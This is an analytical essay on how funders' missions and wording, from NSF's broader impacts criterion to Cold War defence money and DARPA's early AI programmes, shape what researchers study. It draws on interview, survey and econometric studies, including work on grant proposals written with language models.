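NSF's broader impacts criterion, which asks how a project will benefit society, is the closest thing in open competitions to a formal request for mission language. Applicants mostly answer it with teaching and outreach. *Quantifying and Assessing Trends on the National Science Foundation's Broader Impact Criterion*, which draws on award abstracts and interviews with programme officers, finds that researchers most often promised to improve public understanding of science, engage the public or help build a diverse workforce. Programme officers complained of "pie in the sky" statements. *Opportunities for impact*, which compares 360 funded abstracts in biology, engineering and the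 mathematical and physical sciences, finds that the promises also vary by discipline.

Applicants can make these promises without changing their research. For example, a laboratory can offer a summer place to a school pupil whatever it studies. If most researchers meet the criterion this way, it has little effect on what they study, though it may still affect how they spend their time outside the laboratory.

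Watts, George and Levey (2015), in *Achieving Broader Impacts in the National Science Foundation, Division of Environmental Biology*, used confidential files to follow promises from the proposal to the project report. They first compared 280 funded proposals with their public abstracts and found that 96% of the proposals included at least one broader impact activity, but only 66% of the abstracts mentioned one. Studies that search abstracts for public benefits will therefore miss many of the promises applicants made.

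They then took a random sample of 316 proposals from 2000 to 2010, half of them funded, and recorded which of five kinds of activity each one included. Funded proposals included slightly more activities than unfunded ones, 534 against 485, or about 3.4 per proposal against 3.1. But they included 16.7% fewer activities in the benefits to society category, the one closest to mission language.

This doesn't mean that promising benefits to society hurts an application, because Watts and colleagues didn't adjust their count for the quality of the science. They also counted a benefit to society only if the applicant planned to engage with the public or an agency, for example by training its staff, so a sentence about competitiveness without such a plan would not have counted.

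### How much weight the promises carry

Reviewers' comments suggest that they paid limited attention to the criterion. Summaries of the panel discussions mentioned fewer activities than applicants had proposed, for both funded and unfunded proposals. Watts and colleagues concluded that the criterion may have had little influence on panels' recommendations.

NSF staff describe something similar. In a survey by its governing board, the National Science Board (2025), 61% said they gave more weight to intellectual merit than to broader impacts, 34% weighed the two equally and 5% gave more weight to broader impacts. Nearly all, 96%, found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53% said so of broader impacts. Just over 200 staff answered each question, according to slides from the Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026). Applicants are confused too. Iverson, O'Connell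 and colleagues tested a scoring guide for broader impacts and found researchers unsure how to combine its parts into a single score, more than 27 years after the Board introduced the criterion.

A criterion with less weight can still change who wins. Kimmerling, Vernon and colleagues, who want NSF to take broader impacts more seriously, complained in the summer of 2026 that reviewers sometimes treat it as a "check box" or a "tie-breaker". A box that every competent applicant ticks doesn't affect who wins, but a tie-breaker decides some awards, and it will decide more when money is short and officers have to reject many good proposals.

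The Board now wants the criterion to matter more. In its 2025 report, it proposed the name "Societal Benefits" and stressed national security and economic competitiveness. It also wants applicants to consider national strategic goals. The last major revision, in 2011, moved in the opposite direction on national goals. CAPR's *Comparative Assessment of Peer Review*, which summarizes a research project that informed that revision, recommended letting researchers name their own impacts instead of working from a list of national needs. In 2026 NSF published draft guidance that keeps both criteria, but according to Kimmerling and colleagues it omits the Board's proposed wording that applicants, reviewers and staff should address the two equally.

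### Whether anyone checks

Watts and colleagues also compared the activities the 158 winners had promised with those they later reported. The totals were close, with 534 promised and 506 reported, and researchers reported more work on infrastructure and on spreading their results than they had promised. These results don't fit the idea that scientists make promises only to win money and then forget them.

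Promises to involve under-represented groups were the exception, with 82 made and 39 reported as carried out. Watts and colleagues put much of this down to good intentions and poor planning. Students who need to earn money over the summer, for instance, may be unable to take an unpaid field course. The researchers also assumed that activities missing from a report hadn't happened, though some grant holders may not have written them down.

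All of this comes from researchers' own accounts. In 2013 NSF began to require them to report on broader impacts in more detail, but twelve years later the Board still listed consistent measures of outcomes as something NSF needed. Even with such measures, an official who could easily confirm a school visit would struggle to check a promise of economic competitiveness, because a basic research project might affect competitiveness decades later or never.

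### Proposals written with language models

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, applicants have been able to produce any of this language with little effort. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, collected about 5,700 confidential applications to NSF and NIH from two American universities, along with 131,000 public award abstracts. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, recorded which words became more common, and used these differences to estimate the share of sentences in later abstracts that a model had altered. Many abstracts showed almost no sign of a model, while the estimates for a second group clustered at around 10 to 15% of sentences.

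Qian and colleagues then measured how distinctive each project was by comparing its abstract with everything the same agency had funded the year before. They compared each researcher's proposals with others by the same person, so differences in ability or usual topic can't explain the results. When researchers moved from low to high use of a model (from the 25th to the 75th percentile), the distinctiveness of their funded projects fell by about five places in a ranking of 100 at NSF and four at NIH. Unfunded and pending applications showed the same pattern.

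This could mean that researchers are proposing more conventional work or that they are describing the same work in more conventional terms. Qian and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because the abstracts from 2021 stayed about as distinctive after the model had rewritten them. But a plain rewrite is a weak test of the second, because an applicant who asks a model to fit a proposal to an agency's priorities may get new aims and benefits attached to the same experiments. Qian and colleagues also found that proposals with heavier model use were no further from the researcher's own earlier proposals, which is some evidence against a change in research direction.

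At NIH, proposals with high use of a language model were about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low use, but at NSF there was no detectable difference. Funded NIH projects with high use also produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but not significantly more papers among the most cited 5% in their field. NSF projects showed no difference in output. Qian and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that NIH reviewers may prefer safe projects that will reliably yield papers. Researchers may also use a model more often when a project is already safe, in which case the model isn't the cause of either the conventional topic or the award.

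Language models also make word counts in grants harder to interpret. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) searched 221,425 funded abstracts for 68 words and phrases that the models overuse. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation. At NSF, computing was among the areas with the largest increases, so abstracts of AI projects are probably among the most affected. Qian and colleagues found that many of the telltale words are evaluative, so a recent rise in praise may come more from the software than from any decision by the applicant.

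The frequency has since fallen at NSF and UK Research and Innovation but is still climbing at NIH. Naser can't tell whether fewer researchers are using models, newer models write differently or applicants have learned to remove the giveaway words. NIH gave applicants a reason to remove them in July 2025, when it announced that it would not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be the applicant's original work.

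## How researchers respond to a funder's goals

A grant proposal doesn't show what its author would have proposed to a different funder. Several social scientists have tried to find out by asking applicants, and economists have tried to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to switch topics.

### What scientists tell interviewers

For *The art of getting funded* (2006), the sociologist Grit Laudel interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, who depended more and more on outside grants as university budgets shrank. Their strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research differed between the two countries and between top scientists and the rest. Laudel concluded that adapting affected the research itself, including its quality. In a handbook chapter, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (2023), she sorted responses into four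 groups: trying to change the funding environment, pursuing particular grants, deciding how to use the money they have, and adapting the content of their research.

Later studies have looked most closely at health research. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* (Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen, 2022) is based on interviews in 2016 with ten biomedical scientists at the University of Copenhagen. Five worked in an ordinary department and struggled to win grants. The other five worked in two well-equipped centres that a foundation linked to a drug company had funded for ten years. *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* (O'Kane, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 41 scientists who had grants from New Zealand's Health Research Council, six of whom had also sat on its review committees.

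For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (2017), Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed 50 senior academics at one British and one Australian university about impact statements, the parts of grant applications that describe a project's expected public benefits. Many of the academics described exaggerating in these statements.

The main responses in these interviews fit the earlier definitions unevenly.

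| What researchers did | Who described it | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded the same idea for each funder | Both Copenhagen groups | Relabelling |
| Exaggerated the benefits | British and Australian academics | Relabelling, and decoration if reviewers ignored it |
| Chose the one of their own ideas that best fitted a call | Copenhagen centres, New Zealand | Redirection |
| Moved to a topic with more money | Copenhagen department | Redirection |
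| Made a project more applied | Copenhagen centres, New Zealand | Redirection |
| Asked safer questions | Copenhagen centres, New Zealand | None of the four |

Scientists in both Copenhagen groups said they had to frame their work to suit funders more than they used to. Competition alone may cause this, even if the funder asks for nothing new. Serrano Velarde (2018), in *The Way We Ask for Money*, studied 80 successful proposals that chemists and political scientists sent to the German Research Foundation between 1975 and 2005. As competition increased in the 1990s, applicants became much more concerned with assuring readers that their projects would succeed, although the foundation's guidelines had hardly changed since 1977. Competition could also explain a rise in mission language, as applicants copy whatever they think wins funding.

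Some scientists described redirecting their research. One in New Zealand spoke of "massaging" an application until "we did the study that their criteria wanted", which was possibly not the one the team would have chosen. Another made a basic research programme more applied under what felt like pressure from the funder. A department scientist in Copenhagen switched topics more often than before in the hope of finding more "hits".

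A centre scientist described a form of redirection that is harder to notice. A group with early results for ten projects will submit the ones that suit a call, even if the scientist would rather work on the ninth. All ten are the group's own ideas, so nobody has told the scientist what to study, but the ninth project has to wait or never happens. This may be why all five centre scientists told Kladakis and colleagues that they could largely follow their own interests, while several also said that funding influenced what they worked on. Four of the five department scientists said that they could not do the research they wanted.

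Researchers can also put off work on a subject until it fits a funder's goals. A scientist with an international reputation in one subject returned to New Zealand from the United States and waited five years until a study of it there seemed worth proposing, because the subject "just wasn't on the agenda".

Other researchers can look for funders who already want the work they do. *Hunting or gathering, feasting or starving*, which draws on two earlier studies, describes advanced researchers who collected money from several suitable sources without adapting much. Some early-career researchers instead chased any source and sometimes changed the content of their research to get money. Grimpe (2012), in *Extramural research grants*, studied more than 800 scientists in Germany and found that they specialised in certain kinds of grant. Both results suggest that a funder's goals work partly by selecting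 researchers whose work already fits, although a scientist can specialise in one kind of grant without sharing the funder's goals.

### Safer questions and borrowed money

The move to safer questions fits none of the four definitions, because researchers make it in response to cautious reviewers and scarce money, whatever the funder's goal. A reviewer in New Zealand recalled a committee that funded six of 93 applications. Scientists told O'Kane and colleagues that, with odds like these, they cut the riskiest parts of their plans and collected extensive evidence before applying, because "you practically have to have half the grant done". Their work was still health research, but it was more predictable. A funder that wanted breakthroughs for patients could therefore get fewer of them, even if it got more projects on its topic.

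The preliminary work behind a grant proposal also needs funding. One New Zealand scientist had a promising idea but no data, and needed a different grant to collect them. Others quietly fund this work from an existing grant, as Gläser and Laudel report. This gives researchers some protection from steering by funders, because a grant for one goal also pays for the work they want to do next.

That protection may be shrinking. A New Zealand scientist recalled that researchers could once win a grant and never address its aims, as long as they published papers, and complained that they now had to keep to their original plan. If other funders have also become stricter, that weakens the argument that mission language is decoration because nobody checks.

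Interviews are good evidence that all these responses happen but poor evidence of how common each one is. O'Kane and colleagues spoke only to winners, and 69 of the 110 they contacted did not take part. Kladakis and colleagues make no causal claim, and the money that most concerned their interviewees came from private foundations with drug company ties, whose goals differ from a government's. Scientists may also blame funders for decisions they would have made anyway, or play down how far they have adapted to funders' goals. Gläser and Laudel point out that researchers who lose grant competitions have been studied very little, though those who need money most would probably change the most.

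### The price of a new topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, looked at which funding calls scientists applied to and which they ignored, using 453 targeted calls that NIH issued from 2006 to 2009. Each call had its own review panel and money set aside for its topic, typically $2 million to $3 million.

Staff told Myers that these topics come mainly from members of Congress, who ask for research on particular diseases, and from NIH staff, who look for areas where the agency has no active grants. Requests from Congress are often much broader by the time they reach scientists. For example, after the 2016 Zika outbreak, Congress asked for research on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call for countermeasures against a long list of pathogens.

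To estimate the price of a change in direction, Myers first measured how close each scientist's past papers were to each call, using an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. It gives two documents, *a* and *b*, this score:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*), where *w*(*j*, *x*) = λ(*j*, *x*) × √(1/*f*(*j*))

The sum runs over every topic *j*. The term *f* is how often the topic occurs across all documents, and λ is larger if document *x* mentions it many times. Suppose λ is always 1, one document in 100 mentions vaccines, and one in 10,000 mentions the Zika virus. If a paper and a call both mention vaccines, that topic adds 100 to the score. If both also mention Zika, that adds another 10,000. (The real scores are on a different scale.) Stock phrases about improving public health would add almost nothing, because so many documents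 contain them. The score therefore mostly reflects the subject of the research rather than its mission language.

The second step was to estimate how far a scientist would have to move from their past work. Applicants don't always propose exactly what the call describes, so Myers compared their past work with both the call and their application. He found that each doubling of the score for the first comparison, whether from 5 to 10 or from 20 to 40, went with about the same rise in the score for the second. This pattern made it possible to predict how far scientists who didn't apply would have had to move.

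Myers then modelled the decision to apply. A scientist enters a competition if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of entering, and both depend on how similar the call is to the scientist's past work. The benefit also depends on the money available and the number of rivals expected. If the model left out rivals, it would underestimate how much scientists care about money, because a larger budget attracts more applicants, so each one's chance of winning rises by less than the budget does.

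Finally, Myers found that money and familiarity both mattered, but familiarity mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the published paper, reports that being in the top 1% of scientists for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. In the paper's online appendix, Myers estimates that scientists would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to move one standard deviation away from their past work.

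One standard deviation is a small step. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A next project close to that work would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. A project one standard deviation further away, which is about as far as the average applicant goes, would be a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. If the dengue project has a one in five chance of winning $250,000 a year, its expected value is $50,000. To be equally attractive, the HIV-related project would need an expected value of $200,000, such as a one in five chance of $1 million a year or a four in five chance of $250,000.

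Marginal Revolution's 2018 blog post *The elasticity of science* reproduces the abstract of an early draft. According to that abstract, the price was an extra $1 million a year, and the costs and benefits of targeted and untargeted research were similar. The published abstract omits the dollar figure and concludes that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for these grants.

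### What the price implies

Few funders can offer four times as much money for every small step they want scientists to take. An ordinary targeted call will mostly attract researchers already working near its topic, so most of its effect will come from selecting those researchers rather than changing what researchers study. This agrees with British evidence that grant holders drift back to their old interests when thematic funding ends.

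The estimate is also evidence about relabelling. If a few new sentences were enough to pass off unrelated work as a fit, scientists whose work was far from a call's topic would have had good reason to apply, but most didn't. They may have expected a panel set up for the call to notice, or they may not have wanted to mislead it. Relabelling is probably easier in open competitions, which have no such panel.

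Myers's estimate of the price could still be too high or too low for other topics. NIH uses targeted calls to fill gaps, and some topics may be neglected because scientists dislike them. If so, moving scientists to more attractive topics would cost less. But the diseases Congress requests tend to have better scientific prospects, so moving scientists to other topics could cost more. Myers also couldn't follow scientists who lost a targeted competition and resubmitted the project to an open one. The call might have changed their research without funding it.

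Larger grants with no topic attached don't seem to change researchers' work much either. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors at about 150 large American research institutions to imagine an unexpected grant that they could spend on any project. They randomly varied the grant's size and length and asked how it would change the professors' work. Realistic changes of 15 to 30% in the grant shifted the chance of choosing a particular strategy, such as riskier projects or projects less related to current work, by only one or two percentage points. Professors offered larger grants were more likely to expand their existing projects. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design affects who applies more than what winners do. The grants were hypothetical, but the answers are consistent with the behaviour of real applicants.

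### The pivot penalty

Scientists also have reason to fear that changing research direction would hurt their reputation. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill and colleagues (2025) measured how far millions of papers and patents departed from their authors' earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals a new paper cites with those the author had cited before. The score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so 0 means the same mix of journals and 1 means no overlap.

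Suppose the computer scientist from the earlier sections has cited a vision journal four times and a learning-theory journal three times. A new paper on drones cites the learning-theory journal three times and a remote-sensing journal four times. Only the learning-theory journal appears in both lists, so the product of the two citation vectors is 3 × 3 = 9. Dividing by the vectors' lengths, 5 and 5, gives a similarity of 0.36. Subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.64, a fairly large move.

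The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less likely their new work was to be among the most cited. This penalty appeared in almost every field, at every career stage and for researchers with and without grants, and it has grown over the past five decades. People may move because they have run out of good ideas, which could itself explain the penalty. Hill and colleagues tested this by looking at moves prompted by outside events, such as the retraction of work that researchers had been building on or the arrival of COVID-19, and still found the penalty.

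A funder has to pay scientists to leave their topic, and this means it may then get weaker work from them. This also helps to explain why so many return to their old topics afterwards. But citations measure what other scientists find useful. During an epidemic, a health department may get more from a competent newcomer's modest paper on the virus causing it than from a highly cited paper on another virus.

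Myers found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists. This is compatible with the penalty if those scientists apply mainly when a call is close to what they already do.

### Anthrax money

The largest American test of a health mission in recent decades followed the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, when someone mailed spores to journalists and senators, killing five people. Within about two years, NIH's annual spending on biodefence research rose from roughly $50 million to roughly $1.5 billion.

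In March 2005 more than 700 microbiologists, led by Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, protested in an open letter to NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, that the agency was drawing scientists away from microbes that make far more people ill. They had counted grants from NIH's infectious disease institute before and after the 2001 attacks.

| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change |
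|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax, plague and four other diseases that could serve as weapons | 33 | 497 | +464 |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 948 | 689 | −259 |
| Microbes that scientists use as models | 490 | 289 | −201 |
| Total | 1,471 | 1,475 | +4 |

The total hardly changed, which could mean that biodefence grants replaced other microbiology grants one for one, or that researchers relabelled their work. The letter counted grants as biodefence if they referred to one of the six diseases, so a laboratory that studied ordinary bacteria could move from the lower rows to the top one by mentioning anthrax in its proposal. The second period was also almost a year shorter, which accounts for some of the fall in the other two rows.

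Zerhouni and Anthony Fauci, who directed the infectious disease institute, replied that Congress had added the biodefence money to the budget, so it had not been taken from other microbiology. They also argued that much of it would pay for basic research that would help against natural infections. They were probably right that Congress would not have given NIH this money to study ordinary bacteria. However, the microbiologists were complaining about the loss of researchers as well as funding. If scientists moved to biodefence to follow the new money, other microbiology would lose researchers even though its budget stayed the same.

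Comparing papers by the same laboratories before and after 2001 would show which explanation is right. Real, large-scale redirection is plausible because the biodefence budget grew about thirtyfold, far more than the fourfold increase that Myers associates with a small change of topic. But many scientists were competing for the new money, so each one's expected funding rose by much less than thirty times. NIH also paid for new high-security laboratories, which give the universities that built them a reason to keep their scientists working on dangerous pathogens long after Congress has lost interest.

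### Health grants and machine learning

NIH spends more on AI than any other federal agency, so health is a plausible place to look for a mission that changed what AI researchers study. Since the early 2010s, NSF and NIH have run a joint programme, now called Smart Health, for teams that combine computing or engineering with medicine. Each project must address an important health problem and make a fundamental contribution to at least two fields, so machine-learning researchers can take part while still working on questions that matter in their own field.

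Nobody seems to have compared the papers of the programme's winners with those of unsuccessful applicants, so its effect on machine learning is unknown. Work on medical data has grown, but it would have grown without the programme. Around 2016 neural networks began to match specialists at reading some kinds of medical image, and companies and universities outside the programme quickly took up the subject.

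The requirement to contribute to two fields also makes the work hard to classify. If the computer scientist joined a hospital team and switched from photographs to X-rays, the classification would depend, as with the drone footage, on whether the papers address new difficulties, such as machines that differ between hospitals.

Health research funding may have changed machine learning more by paying for data than by paying for projects. NIH grants helped a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology build MIMIC, a database of anonymised records from tens of thousands of patients at a Boston hospital. Researchers can use it free after some training and a data agreement. Machine-learning groups around the world have since worked on predicting death or sepsis in intensive care, and many of them never applied to NIH. Most serious illness happens outside intensive care, so these groups probably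 chose it because the data were available. If so, public money led them to a problem that no mission statement had singled out.

A researcher could test this by following groups that published on MIMIC and checking whether they had worked on health before, whether they continued to, and whether similar groups without access to the data also moved into health.

### Why AI researchers may move more easily

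Equipment accounts for some of the cost of moving that Myers describes. A single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and many pieces are useful only for certain kinds of experiment. AI researchers mostly need processors, which work equally well for photographs, X-rays and drone footage, and many universities share them. Much of the skill carries over too, because researchers now use similar neural networks for images, text and sound. The price of a small move for an AI researcher should therefore be well below four times the expected funding, though nobody seems to have measured it.

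AI research groups still face obstacles when they move into a new field. A group that moves into medicine needs doctors who will work with it, permission to use patients' records and enough medical knowledge to tell a useful prediction from a trivial one. A group that moves into defence may need data that the military won't release. A funder can reduce these obstacles by providing data and partners, which may be cheaper than offering larger grants.

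The high-security laboratories kept microbiologists in biodefence, but an AI group that took up drones for a grant can drop them when the grant ends, and its processors will be just as useful for the next topic. AI funders may therefore find it easier to redirect researchers but harder to keep them.

Relabelling is also likely to be easier in AI. A computer scientist can truthfully offer the same work to doctors, carmakers and the military, whereas a virologist who studies dengue can't easily claim to be working on cancer. AI is what sociologists call an umbrella term, a broad name that attracts support for work with unclear boundaries. Gläser and Laudel cite Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent's finding that researchers in nanotechnology and synthetic biology, two other fields with umbrella names, stayed firmly rooted in their original disciplines. A vision researcher and a statistician may both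 say they work on AI for health but have little else in common.

Myers's findings on familiarity probably apply to AI research better than his price estimate does. AI researchers also know their own subject best and have their reputations in it, and the pivot penalty appears in almost every field. But AI researchers may lose less by changing subjects, because their subjects are younger. Someone who takes up a three-year-old topic is at most three years behind its leading specialists, while a newcomer to virology may be decades behind.

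The speed of AI research also makes changes in the field harder to attribute to a funder. Between 2021 and 2024, many AI researchers started working on large language models, with or without grants. To avoid crediting the funder with that change, a study would have to compare grant winners with researchers equally exposed to the new models, such as applicants who narrowly missed the same grant.

The measuring tools also need changing. Myers used an algorithm built for biomedical texts, and a study of AI would have to test whether it still distinguishes topics. The pivot score could miss changes of topic, because AI researchers publish mostly at a few large conferences that accept papers on every subject. Someone who moved from vision to language might go on citing the same conferences and appear not to have changed topics.

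It also takes time to fund a goal after choosing it, well over a year for White House priorities. A virologist can expect dengue to remain a problem throughout a five-year grant, but an AI call that names a particular technique may be out of date before the grant's first student starts. Officials can avoid this by naming a broad problem, as NIH did when it put Zika on a list of pathogens. But more existing projects fit a broader call, so researchers have to change their work less to apply.

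## Military justification and the label of basic research

American defence agencies have funded basic research, the broadest topic a funder can name, since the 1940s. They tell Congress that the work will help to win wars, although basic research by definition has no specific application in view. Historians have argued for decades about which description better fits Cold War physics. The same question arises for AI, which also developed with defence funding.

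### Forman, Kevles and Cold War physics

The historian Paul Forman started the argument in 1987 with a long quantitative study of American physics, whose results Kaiser (2020) summarized in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in about fifteen years, starting on the eve of the Second World War. In 1949, 96% of it came from defence-related agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian body that ran the nuclear weapons complex. In 1954 their share was 98%, even though Congress had founded NSF four years earlier. On these figures, all other funders together spent only about half as much on basic physics in 1954 as the whole country had before the war (2% of 25 is 0.5).

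Forman's main example was quantum electronics, the field that gave rise to the laser. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. After the war, defence agencies supplied nearly all the money for academic physics.
2. These agencies valued physics mainly for techniques and devices that the military could use.
3. Physicists needed money, instruments and students, so they took up problems that the agencies would support, while believing that they still chose freely.
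4. Physics therefore moved towards devices and away from the fundamental questions it would otherwise have pursued.

Forman called the effect "distorting", and historians were still trading barbs over the word a quarter of a century later, according to Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*. The best-known reply came from Daniel Kevles in 1990. Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, agreed that defence agencies were the main patrons but drew another conclusion:

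1. What physicists study has always depended on who pays and what society wants, so there was no purer physics from which the military could have diverted them.
2. Physicists helped to decide what the money was for. From 1951, for example, a committee of scientists advised the White House and helped to speed up the missile programme.
3. High-energy particle physics flourished alongside the quantum and microelectronics that the military needed.
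4. Defence money therefore made physics more varied and drew it into national security research, without spoiling it.

Forman and Kevles disagree less about what happened than about what to compare it with. Forman's argument depends on a physics that would have existed without the defence money, and Kevles denies that anyone can describe one. But defence money could redirect physicists to different problems even if their earlier ones were no purer. Someone who would have studied cosmic rays on a small university budget, and who instead spends ten years on microwave devices, has changed problems whether or not cosmic rays were the nobler subject. Kevles's reply is a good answer to the charge that the money distorted physics, but it doesn't show that physicists would have worked on the same problems without it.

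They may also be describing different aspects of the same growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physics expands from 100 people, 80 of them working on fundamental questions, to 1,000 people, 400 of them on such questions. Fundamental physics has grown fivefold, but its share of the field has fallen from 80% to 40%.

Bromberg (2006), in *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America*, re-examined papers in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields Forman had studied, and found that scientists working on military devices were pursuing fundamental questions at the same time. This makes it unlikely that device work simply replaced fundamental research, though it can't settle how the same scientists would have divided their time under a different funder.

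Military problems sometimes led to new basic science. According to Physics Today's *cold war science*, Benjamin Wilson argues that nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light alters the materials it passes through, began in the early 1960s with the prospect of shooting down missiles with lasers. Its founders moved easily between secret work for government contractors and open work at universities. If Wilson is right, interest in missile defense led these physicists into fundamental research.

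Military funders did not always get the answers they wanted. Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, mention a military-funded project whose researchers interviewed Soviet refugees and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wished to believe.

Soviet scientists were under more pressure to use mission language than American scientists were, because official doctrine had no place for merely theoretical work. The more successful ones kept doing basic research and learned to describe it in what Wolfe calls "Communist code".

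### Patient money

AI got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Within ten years, its main American laboratories depended on funding from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which the defence department set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Kevles's reply is even stronger for AI than for physics, because AI has no civilian history from before defence funding.

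In 1962 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took over ARPA's computing office, whose official subject was military command and control. He reasoned that commanders would need interactive computers, and on that basis funded interactive computing and AI at a few universities, notably MIT, Carnegie and Stanford. He and his successors chose people they trusted, gave them large sums for several years and mostly let them pick their own problems. Researchers seldom had to write the mission language themselves because the programme managers did it.

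*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews of about an hour each with 26 people in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The older academics remembered this period as one of "patient money" from DARPA, which required no deliverables or even a statement of work. Groups showed one another small demonstrations, and one interviewee said the measure of performance was amazement that a machine could do such a thing at all. These recollections come from people who stayed in the field and did well there.

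A funder that doesn't demand quick results can still shape research by choosing whom to fund. In 1968, a student who wanted to work on AI had few places to go, and ARPA's managers had largely decided which ones.

University advocates still describe this history from the researchers' side. Pyati's *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense* traces the neural networks now in military systems to "curiosity-driven research" by people with no clear military application in mind, and credits the defence department with helping to pay for it. Both statements can be true if an official like Licklider justifies the research to Congress while the researchers follow their own interests. Pyati wrote the article for an association of research universities after the department had named AI among six critical technologies in November 2025, and it uses the researchers' lack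 of a military aim as part of a military case for funding universities.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969, as opposition to the Vietnam War grew, Senator Mike Mansfield got Congress to bar the defence department from paying for any research not directly related to "a specific military function". An essay in The Point argues that Mansfield meant to starve the military and failed. Military research didn't shrink, but its funding shifted strongly towards applied work.

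The Pentagon partly welcomed this. In the 1950s and 1960s it had funded physicists' own projects in case something useful came of them, but its studies had found the results disappointing. One of these studies, Project Hindsight, traced about 700 advances behind 20 weapons systems and attributed fewer than 1% of them to basic research without a military aim.

A year later, Congress softened the wording to require only a potential relationship to a military function. Almost any computing research can pass that test, and a similar one remains in today's defence grant rules. Even so, officials now knew that Congress might ask what a project was for, and they began asking researchers the same question.

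In AI, the same laboratories then took on different projects. Researchers at SRI in California had spent six years on Shakey, a wheeled robot that planned its own way around a few rooms with large blocks in them. ARPA would not keep funding the work. The group's next large project was a computer adviser that would talk a technician through repairing equipment such as an air compressor, which would be useful to an army. At Stanford, a group known for a program that worked out the structure of molecules built a program that interpreted sonar signals from the ocean.

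Both groups turned to new problems, so this was redirection, but they kept much of their earlier research. The repair adviser, like the robot, had to plan a sequence of steps, and work on it produced one of the best-known planning programs of the 1970s. Like the drone footage, this case is hard to classify because the method stayed the same while the application changed.

It is uncertain how much of this the Mansfield Amendment caused, because ARPA's managers had also grown impatient with AI. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, expected researchers to explain without jargon what they were trying to do and who would care if they succeeded. Hans Moravec, a doctoral student at Stanford in those years, later recalled that people who had promised ARPA too much felt they couldn't promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more.

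Congress also raised NSF's budget, and some basic research moved there. The scientists involved no longer had to show that their work was useful to the military, but they now risked public ridicule. NSF's work was open to public inspection, and from 1975 to 1988 Senator William Proxmire gave a monthly "Golden Fleece Award" to research he considered silly or useless.

### A thousand words of speech

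ARPA's speech understanding programme ran from 1971 to 1976 and cost about $15 million. Unlike most earlier AI funding, it had a numerical target and a deadline. A committee under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University drew up the target. By 1976, a system should understand connected speech from several cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a limited subject, and get fewer than 10% of sentences wrong. Several committee members came from laboratories that later took part, so researchers had helped to draw up the target they then had to meet.

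Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon, beat the target. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and correctly interpreted about 95% of its test sentences, while a rival from the research company BBN correctly interpreted 44%. But Harpy's grammar allowed an average of 33 possible words at each point in a sentence, and the rival's allowed 196, so the two programs were not attempting the same task. Harpy stored every sentence its grammar permitted in one large network and searched for the path that best matched the sound. It did little of the reasoning about meaning that the word "understanding" suggests.

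The programme led groups that had worked on problem solving or written language to spend up to five years on speech, as ARPA intended. Its target also rewarded researchers who restricted the language their systems had to handle over those who tried to make them understand more of it, which ARPA probably didn't intend.

Although the target had been met, ARPA's managers saw no system they could use and declined to fund a successor. IBM, which had no part in the programme, continued working on speech recognition for its own reasons, and defence money returned to the field in the 1980s, partly through the Strategic Computing Initiative. Meanwhile, the Stanford sonar system had used the design of Hearsay-II, Carnegie Mellon's other speech program.

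### From demonstrations to yearly scores

Many of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed date the shift to measurement much later, to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when benchmarks spread through the field. A benchmark is a shared set of test problems on which different groups compare their scores. One interviewee attributed much of the shift to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. This person said that before Tether, the agency had funded "crazy" ideas that just might lead to a breakthrough, and that under him it ran the metrics every year.

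That account probably attributes too much to one director. Other interviewees named earlier DARPA managers, Gururaja and colleagues point to a change of priorities in the mid-1980s, and the speech programme already had a numerical target in 1971.

Researchers in the field had their own reasons to want scores. Some interviewees attributed the change to the arrival of methods from statistics and machine learning. Others thought the community had become too large for researchers to judge by reputation whose results to trust. The number of people publishing in the field's main venues each year rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022.

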